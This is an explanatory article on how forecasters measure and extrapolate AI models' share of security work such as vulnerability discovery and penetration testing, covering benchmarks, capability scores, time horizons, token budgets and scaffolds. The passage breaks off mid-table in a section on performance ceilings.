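# Forecasting how AI's share of a security task grows with model capability

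## What does it mean for AI to do a share of a security task?

Each new generation of AI models can do more computer security work, from searching software for flaws to staging mock attacks that test an organisation's defences. To predict how much the next generation will do, forecasters define a task, give it to a series of models from weaker to stronger, record what share of it each model completes, and extrapolate the trend.

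Suppose three successive models complete 5%, 10% and 19% of a task. The share has roughly doubled each time. If it kept doubling, the next two models would complete 38% and 76%, and the one after them 152%, which is impossible. A curve that flattens as it nears 100% also fits the first three figures, but gives 33%, 51% and 69% for the next three models. So even a forecaster who is sure that growth will continue has to choose between 51% and 76% for the model after next.

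We first need to know what the 19% is a share of. A model might have solved 19 of 100 separate problems, completed six of the 32 steps in one long simulated attack, or done the work that takes up 19% of an expert's hours. These are very different achievements, and the three shares grow at different rates.

### The work itself

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use, ideally before an attacker finds them. The search is only part of the job. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the other steps in securing the Firefox browser: deciding where in the code to look, discarding duplicate reports, judging how serious each flaw is, writing the fix and shipping it. A model that found every flaw would have done the whole task if the forecaster defines it as the search alone, but only a modest part if the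 definition includes these other steps.

Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. According to NIST, the US standards institute, testers mimic real attacks to find ways past a system's security features, usually by combining weaknesses to gain more access than any single one would give. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and a number of AI systems test a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

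Alert triage is part of defenders' daily work. Monitoring software raises alarms around the clock, many of them false, and an analyst decides which to investigate and which of those are urgent.

### How a test produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Security benchmarks often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained target and prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began by testing models with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and then added multi-step simulations. AISI describes this progression in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic. The simulations run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers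 can stage attacks safely.

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called a scaffold turns it into an AI agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can run a command, read the result and try something else. The scaffold strongly affects the agent's score. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, improving the scaffold while keeping the model fixed raised success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

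In the same experiment, AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that the unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The token budget is the number a model may use in one attempt, so it is a measure of computing effort, and it varies widely between tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports budgets of 2.5 million tokens per task for the institute's short cyber tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges.

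*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), builds on an earlier trial in which people had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges with help from 2025 chatbots. The help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running on newer models. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models, the scaffold and the human's role all changed between the two trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models.

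For that, forecasters need a capability ladder, which is a series of models ordered from weaker to stronger and tested on the same task under the same conditions. The 5%, 10% and 19% above would be the results from a ladder of three models.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, the research non-profit that introduced the measure, times paid professionals on most of its tasks, then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. Using the same approach, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. The doubling time is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double.

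A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

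METR also requires a long task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. By that rule, Mozilla's search counts as many separate tasks however large the browser is, because each job looked for bugs in one target file. An attack in which every stage depends on the one before counts as a single long task.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

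Every test of this sort eventually saturates, meaning that models solve nearly everything in it and it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed on it. If the top models cluster at a middling score, the paper calls that stagnation, and the test can still measure improvement. AISI's short cyber tasks are nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the next model from a share of 100%.

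### Ways of counting the share

The simplest measure is the share of items solved, or the number of separate problems a model gets right divided by the number in the set. Software can score it automatically, so it is well suited to comparing many models. AISI's trends report uses it for apprentice-level cyber tasks, which match the skills of someone early in a security career. The best models solved under 9% of these tasks in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. In alert triage, the items would be alerts. The measure's weakness is that a five-minute item counts as much as a five-hour one.

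On a cyber range, evaluators count the steps a model completes. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Evaluators can see progress in the average number of steps completed long before any model reaches the end, which suits a government body that wants early warning. But the steps come in order, so if a model gets stuck at the tenth, evaluators can't tell whether it could do the twentieth. On another range, AISI tested stages in isolation, which avoids this problem but treats the steps as separate items again.

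A security manager planning staffing would care more about the share of expert hours that AI replaces. This measure weights each piece of work by the time an expert needs for it, which means experts have to be timed. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR warns that its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge an employee would have.

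The share of findings credited to AI is the fraction of all vulnerabilities found or fixed in some period that AI found. It is measured on real work instead of a test, and software makers can use it to judge whether their AI tools are worth using. But the result depends on what counts as a finding. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme of AI-assisted vulnerability hunting, but VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, counts only 126 published entries in the public CVE catalogue that resulted from them. The other findings were not necessarily worthless, since one CVE entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla put 316 bugs from a single Firefox release under just three entries.

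Calculating AI's share of a task requires a total that includes the AI's work. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity Firefox flaws in two weeks, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. That fifth is not a share, because the model found the flaws in February 2026 and the 2025 total doesn't include them. Mozilla's figures for April 2026 do give a share, since Claude Mythos Preview found at least 271 (64%) of the 423 security bugs fixed that month.

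The strictest measure of AI's share is the fraction of whole tasks it finishes without help. It matters most for judging whether an unskilled attacker could hand an entire job to AI, or whether a firm could run a test without a human tester. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, a 60% share by this measure. The measure is a poor guide for early forecasting because it can stay at zero through several generations of models while the share of steps completed rises.

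### A 40-hour penetration test

Suppose a penetration test takes an expert 40 hours and divides into ten sub-tasks. AI completes the six quickest, which would take the expert 8 hours in total. AI's share is then 60% of sub-tasks, 20% of expert hours and 0% of whole tests completed without human help. All three figures are correct, and a vendor, a manager and a regulator could each choose a different one in good faith.

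Suppose a task is a chain of ten sub-tasks. AI can do the first three, fails at the fourth, and could do three of the later ones if someone got it past the fourth. Without help, it stops after three of the ten, so its share is 30%.

Now a stronger model arrives that can also do one of the long sub-tasks, worth 12 hours.

| Share of the 40-hour test | First model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Items (sub-tasks) | 60% | 70% |
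| Expert hours | 20% | 50% |
| Whole tests finished alone | 0% | 0% |

AI's share appears to grow slowly when measured in items, but it has more than doubled when measured in hours and has not changed by the strictest count. Fitting a trend to each of these rows would produce three different forecasts, and each would apply only to its own measure.

### What AI can do, what people use it for and what it saves

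The 20% of expert hours in the example is the share that AI can do under test. Suppose the client allows AI on only four of the six sub-tasks, worth 5 hours in total. The firm then uses AI for 12.5% of the hours. If the tester also spends 2 hours instructing the agent and checking its output, the firm saves 3 hours of labour, or 7.5%. Public discussion tends to quote the 20% figure as if it were the labour saved.

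Anthropic's study of AI and the labour market gives a rough measurement of the first gap outside security. It compared what language models could in theory help with and what people use Claude models for at work, weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them. For computer and mathematical occupations, the figures were 94% and 33%. The 94% is based on 2023 ratings of whether a language model, sometimes with extra software, could make a task at least twice as fast, so it doesn't show how many tasks AI could finish alone. The 33% covers only one company's products. Still, the reasons Anthropic suggests for the gap would also apply to security: legal limits, the need for particular software, and the need for a human to verify the result.

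It is harder to measure how much labour AI saves than how much people use it. Lin and colleagues report that some versions of their agent cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional tester. That 70% difference leaves out the time people spend weeding out false alarms, and the AI agents raised more of these than the humans did. At Mozilla, where AI found most of the bugs, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

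METR (2026) points out that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more work. Some tasks are also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, whereas METR usually reports horizons at a 50% success rate. To measure the labour saved, researchers would have to record how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. METR suggests screen recordings as one source of this data, since they capture much more detail than a list of tasks solved and failed.

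## How are models ranked and tested so that their results can be compared?

A capability ladder ranks models, but to extrapolate from it a forecaster also needs to know how far apart they are. On a chart with task share on the vertical axis, the horizontal axis sets those distances. For that axis, forecasters use each model's release date, the amount of computation used to train it, or a capability score, which is a single number for general ability that researchers estimate from the model's results on many benchmarks.

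### Release date, training compute or a capability score

Models can be ranked by release date, which is public for almost every model and suits planners who want forecasts with dates. But models released together can differ greatly. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini on the same day in August 2025. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 nano solved 8% of a set of difficult maths problems and GPT-5 mini solved 19%. Forecasters usually deal with this by keeping only the models that were the best available when they came out. This discards data, and security tests often have little to begin with. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from a period of eighteen months. A trend against date also assumes that the causes of past progress, such as bigger budgets and better training methods, will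 keep driving it at the same pace.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chart with compute on its horizontal axis misses the progress that comes from more efficient methods, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, though its results for individual model families were consistent with anything from no fall to a fiftyfold one. On the paper's central estimate, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on its scale, while the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so a chart against compute would leave out more than half of the progress.

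Compute data are also scarce, because developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, seldom disclose how much compute they used. According to a comment in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure how ability grows with compute under a single training recipe for only three model families, all versions of Meta's downloadable LLaMA. The strongest models in AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are closed.

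A scaling law relates performance to compute, and researchers normally establish one by training a series of models of increasing size. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use models that others have already released. They reduced the models' benchmark results to a few general abilities and related those abilities to compute within each model family. They could then use these abilities to predict results on harder tasks. Ho and colleagues also summarise many benchmarks, but assume nothing about how ability depends on compute.

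This kind of capability score needs only benchmark results, which developers and independent testers publish for closed models too. Its main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability.

### How researchers estimate a capability score

The statistical methods come from school testing. Marks from different exams can't be compared directly, because one exam may have been harder. But if some students sat both, their results show how much harder it was, and all the students can be placed on the same scale. Many AI models have results on several benchmarks, so they can be placed on a common scale in the same way.

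Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They assume that each score follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ traces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model half a unit below it scores 12%. If the slope is 2, they score 73% and 27%. A benchmark whose questions range from easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because models' scores on it rise gradually as they improve.

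The log-odds of a score p, log(p/(1−p)), equal α × (C − D), which is linear in capability. Each extra unit of capability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it adds many more percentage points to a score near 50% than to one near 0% or 100%.

To estimate C, D and α, the researchers start with every capability and difficulty set to 0 and every slope set to 1. Software calculates the scores these values predict, compares them with the real scores, and adjusts the values to reduce the squared errors, repeating until further adjustments no longer help. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there is little data.

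The scale is arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if these were doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65.

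The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a best estimate of each score and the uncertainty around it. The index's scale has a different zero point and unit size, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which share a release date, are about three points apart on this scale.

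### How much one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked how closely their formula reproduces the real scores. The average R² was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average every time. Because the formula was fitted to these same scores, the figures show how well one number summarises known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

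Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Much security work is reading and writing code, so a general score may underestimate how well models that specialise in coding would do at it.

Epoch AI also publishes scores for particular fields, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. These scores keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from its results in one field. The cyber score also uses security benchmarks that are not in the general index. It should track security ability more closely, but a forecaster has to check that the task being forecast isn't one of the benchmarks used to calculate the score. Otherwise the score will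 seem to predict the task partly because it was calculated from results on that task.

On new and very hard benchmarks, nearly every model may score close to zero. The data then cover only the flat bottom of the S-curve, and many combinations of slope and difficulty fit them about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, a forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect models to start succeeding later than they will.

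### Turning model results into human hours

Capability scores have no unit that a security manager would recognise. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converts them into human working time without timing people on each new benchmark. It uses the same S-shaped formula, but applies it to individual tasks that a model either passes or fails, so every task gets its own difficulty.

To convert difficulty into time, they took 170 tasks for which METR had published human completion times and compared each task's difficulty with the logarithm of its time. The relationship is close to linear (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. For an untimed task, they use which models solve it to estimate its difficulty, then read the time off the line. The same line converts a model's capability into a 50% time horizon, because a model has a 50% chance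 of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability.

They tried this on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions, with records of how long the first human solver took. Their estimates were between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the challenges they included. Estimates that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the task descriptions were consistently too high.

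The test was easier than it looks, though, because Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved. A task with only failures gives no reliable estimate of difficulty, but these are the challenges whose difficulty forecasters most want to know. On the rest, the R² was just 0.45, so the method can estimate roughly how long a task takes but is much worse at telling which of two similar tasks takes longer. The straight line is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

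Different methods can rank the same models differently. Liu and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. A small gap between two scores near the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model is stronger.

### Forecasting in two stages

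A capability score lets a forecaster split the forecast into a capability trend, which shows how fast the best models' scores rise over time, and a task curve, which shows what share of the task a model with a given score completes. The forecaster extends the trend to a future date, then uses the curve to convert the projected score into a share of the task. Epoch AI publishes task curves for many benchmarks, showing the expected result at each level of its capability index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in results, and the benchmark saturates quickly.

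Suppose the three models from the start, which completed 5%, 10% and 19% of a task, have these release dates and capability scores on Ho and colleagues' scale.

| Model | Release | Capability score | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 2.0 | 5% |
| B | October 2025 | 2.2 | 10% |
| C | January 2026 | 2.4 | 19% |

Each gain of 0.2 in capability adds about 0.75 to the log-odds of the share, so the task curve has a slope of about 3.7. The curve reaches 50% at a capability of 2.79. Suppose model C is the best available in January 2026 and the best models keep gaining 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured. The best model of January 2027 would then score 2.95 and complete 65% of the items. Their 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which gives a share of 56% to 74%.

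Fitting the share directly against date, again as a straight line in log-odds, gives a forecast of only 44% for January 2027. This fit uses only the three models and assumes that progress continues at their average pace. They gained 0.4 units of capability in a year, less than the general trend, and half of that gain came in the last three months. The two-stage forecast instead takes its pace from the much longer record of the best models across many benchmarks.

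The task curve can also include models that were never the best of their time. A small, cheap model released last month doesn't help measure how fast the frontier is moving, but it still shows what share of the task a model with its score can do. Once a new model has results on general benchmarks, the curve predicts its share before anyone runs the security test.

However, an error in either half affects the forecast. The range of 56% to 74% accounts for uncertainty about the pace of progress but not about the task curve, which is based on three models. The share could also jump while the general score barely changes if developers start training models specifically for security. Ho and colleagues advise checking for such specialisation before using their score to forecast a single benchmark. Where it is a serious problem, they say, extrapolating that benchmark's own results may work better.

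One of their tests suggests that a combined score usually predicts better than a single benchmark. They used the combined score to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest, and got an R² of 0.85. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high R² is easy to get by chance with so few points.

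In that fit, each gain of about 0.19 in capability doubles the time horizon, so steady growth in capability and exponential growth in time horizons describe the same trend. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures AI capability. A two-stage forecast partly avoids this problem because the task curve turns the score back into a percentage, but it still assumes that the trend will stay straight on the forecaster's chosen scale.

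### How much the token budget matters

A model's measured share also depends on how evaluators run the test. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive security tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the doubling time of 5.7 months that Lyptus found for the period since 2024, an increase that large would take about ten months of model progress.

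Other kinds of work respond quite differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside security and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
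| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets grew little. SWE-Bench Pro's budget did not double. HealthBench is stronger evidence that extra tokens sometimes help little, because the models received over 600 times as many and hardly improved. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help where a model can use them to search, run tools and check its own work.

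Capture-the-flag challenges offer many such opportunities. The same study includes results from ten models on 71 challenges, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. All ten were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out, so their scores are lower bounds on what they would achieve with a larger budget.

Not all security work behaves this way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares how spending affects results on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a benchmark for defensive work. On Cybench, success rises with the money spent on each task, because agents use it to explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at comparatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. If the same holds for other defensive tasks, token budgets will distort comparisons between attack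 and defence as well as between models.

Evaluators can also limit time. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, normally allows two hours per task. With sixteen hours, Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42. The paper attributes the gains to the extra time to build and run attacks, and reports no sign of new cryptanalytic ability. Some of the remaining tasks need more computation than sixteen hours allow, so a longer limit would not raise the share of tasks solved to 100%.

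A test's budget also includes the number of attempts. Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench for 1, 10 and 30 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. Which figure is better depends on the use. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, but a firm relying on an agent to check its network each night needs it to work nearly every time.

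### What a fixed budget does to the trend

AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold and the 2.5-million-token cap on its short cyber tasks both understate what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the remaining one every time when AISI lifted the cap. The cap delays saturation, and because it is the same for every model, a rise in the results reflects a change in the models.

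A token cap also affects the slope of the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose an older model has a time horizon of 1 hour with 2 million tokens and 2 hours with 10 million. By Lyptus's figures, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon is about three times as long with the smaller budget and more than five times as long with the larger one. If an evaluator tested the older model with 2 million tokens and GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million, the horizon would appear to have grown more than tenfold, and much of that growth would come from the larger budget.

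A trend measured at a low fixed budget is therefore likely to understate both the current abilities of a well-funded user and how fast they are growing. It can still be the right trend for estimating what an attacker could do on a small budget. On the capture-the-flag challenges, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. Greater efficiency raises the share at a small budget even if the previous model could have done everything the new one can, given more tokens.

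McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and comparing them at equal budgets. A forecaster can then fit separate trends for low and high budgets.

Results at different spending limits can be compared without a separate run for each limit. *Beyond Success Rate* takes a completed run and works out what the result would have been if the agent had stopped at a lower limit. The method cannot estimate results above the original run's limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no benefit from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low limit, so there was little extra spending to examine. The method also assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way if it had known about the lower limit.

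### Tools and scaffolds

Specialised tools can change the apparent rate of progress even more. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without special tools, no model completed a whole attack on any network. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that converts a model's plan into specific commands. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partially compromised four more.

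By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard, open-source tools, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). On one of them, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, it succeeded in two of five trials. Anthropic says the toolkit had enabled the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5 to succeed by handling technical details, while Sonnet 4.5 can manage similar operations itself on some networks.

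Without the Incalmo toolkit, the share of networks on which a model completes an attack rises from zero for the older models to clearly above zero for the newer ones. With the toolkit, the older models already had at least partial success on nine of the ten networks, so a newer model has little room to improve on that measure. The same two generations could therefore show obvious progress or almost none, depending on whether they use the toolkit. Incalmo helps weaker models most because it supplies skills they lack, whereas a larger token budget tends to help stronger models most.

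Keeping the scaffold fixed avoids mixing improvements in tools with improvements in models, but a scaffold designed around an old model's weaknesses may not suit a new one. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do today often try to get the highest possible performance out of it instead, and Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes techniques meant to do this. Such results are useful for judging current risk, but they can mislead when a forecaster places them on the same trend line as results from a simple scaffold. If evaluators tested the older models on a ladder with Incalmo and the newer ones without it, the results could even show a decline.

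## How is AI's share extrapolated from models already tested?

AI's share has to level off near 0% and 100%, so a forecaster needs to extrapolate it on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The simplest method, drawing a straight line through the shares themselves, eventually gives impossible values. For example, the best-fitting line through 5%, 10% and 19% rises by 7 percentage points per model. It passes 100% twelve models after the last one and gives a share of −3% for the model before the first.

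The odds for a share p are p/(1−p), so a share of 20% has odds of 0.25, 50% has odds of 1 and 80% has odds of 4. Odds have no upper limit, and their logarithm, the log-odds, has no lower limit either. The earlier shares of 5%, 10% and 19% have odds of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.235, each about 2.1 times the one before. Multiplying by the same factor three more times gives the 33%, 51% and 69% shown earlier for a curve that flattens.

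A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped logistic curve when converted back to percentages, the same kind of curve that capability scores use. Going from 1% to 2% takes about as much progress on the log-odds scale as going from 50% to 67%.

Ho and colleagues expect scores to follow an S-curve because a model's score should rise roughly in line with its capability while a test is neither too easy nor too hard, and level off gradually at either end. They add that benchmark scores do tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against training compute or time. This supports S-curves in general, but not the logistic curve in particular.

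### From a time horizon to a chance of success

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, apply the logistic curve to task length. If a model's 50% time horizon is H and a task takes a skilled human time L, their formula for the model's chance of success is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

When a task is as long as the horizon, p is 50%. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the model succeeds 33% of the time if b is 0.5, 20% if b is 1 and 6% if b is 2.

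For each model, the researchers find the values of H and b that best match its passes and failures over about eight attempts at each task. They first convert any graded scores to pass or fail, using human performance as the threshold. They give less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks so that no family dominates the result.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at success rate p is H × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.8 to 1.

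For a job that requires 98% reliability, a model with b = 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour could only take on tasks of up to about 73 seconds. There is little data to check the part of the curve that gives this figure. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

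Taking log-odds turns the formula into

log(p/(1−p)) = b × (log H − log L)

Now suppose the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months. After t months, log H equals log H₀ + (t/T) × log 2, so

log(p/(1−p)) = b × (log H₀ − log L) + (b × log 2 / T) × t

With a constant doubling time, the log-odds of success on every task rise in a straight line over time. The lines for short and long tasks are parallel, because a task's length affects only where its line starts. If b is 1, the odds of success on any task double each time the horizon doubles.

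This result holds only if b is the same for every model. METR's standard method estimates a separate b for each model, but METR found that a single shared b gave better predictions on task families left out of the fit.

The simple formula also requires difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. When they plotted the log-odds of success over time, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincided. A forecaster who relies on the formula would expect a clear gap between AI's shares of these two kinds of work, when there may be hardly any.

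Horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the formula doesn't assume that they grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and found a nearly straight line, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The slope of the line implies that horizons on their software tasks doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

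### One trend, several shares

Suppose a piece of security work consists of four tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Suppose also that the best model has a 50% horizon of 1 hour, b is 1, and the horizon doubles every 5 months. The horizon will then reach 4 hours in 10 months and 16 hours in 20 months.

| | Now | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
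| Success on the 15-minute task | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Success on the 1-hour task | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Success on the 4-hour task | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Success on the 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Mean success rate | 39% | 61% | 81% |
| Share of expert hours | 11% | 29% | 58% |

The share of expert hours is the sum of each task's length times the model's chance of success, divided by the total of 21.25 hours. The 16-hour task accounts for three quarters of that total, so this share stays low until the model can do the longest task.

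Even when the same model improves at the same steady rate, progress can appear to slow down or speed up depending on which share is measured. The mean success rate gains 22 points in the first ten months and 20 in the next ten, so progress appears to slow slightly. The share of expert hours gains 18 points and then 29, so progress appears to speed up. A headline such as "AI's share of security work has doubled in a year" therefore can't be turned into a forecast until we know which share it refers to and how long the tasks are.

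If the job requires all four tasks to succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing it is 0.5% now, 8% after 10 months and 37% after 20.

An error in the horizon shifts every date in the forecast by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates more. If the model's real horizon is 30 minutes instead of 1 hour, every figure in the table comes five months later. If the doubling time is 10 months instead of 5, the 81% comes after 40 months instead of 20. Kwa and colleagues make the same comparison for the date when a model reaches a one-month horizon, starting from OpenAI's o1. Halving o1's measured horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

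### The ceiling problem

The curves so far level off at 100%, but the highest share AI could reach may be lower because some test items are faulty or because the task includes steps that only a person is allowed to take. A forecaster can adapt the method to a lower ceiling by dividing every share by the ceiling before calculating its log-odds. With a ceiling of 40%, shares of 5% and 10% become 12.5% and 25%.

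Suppose two models, equally spaced on the capability ladder with the ones that follow, complete 5% and 10% of a task.

| Model | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (measured) | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd (measured) | 10% | 10% |
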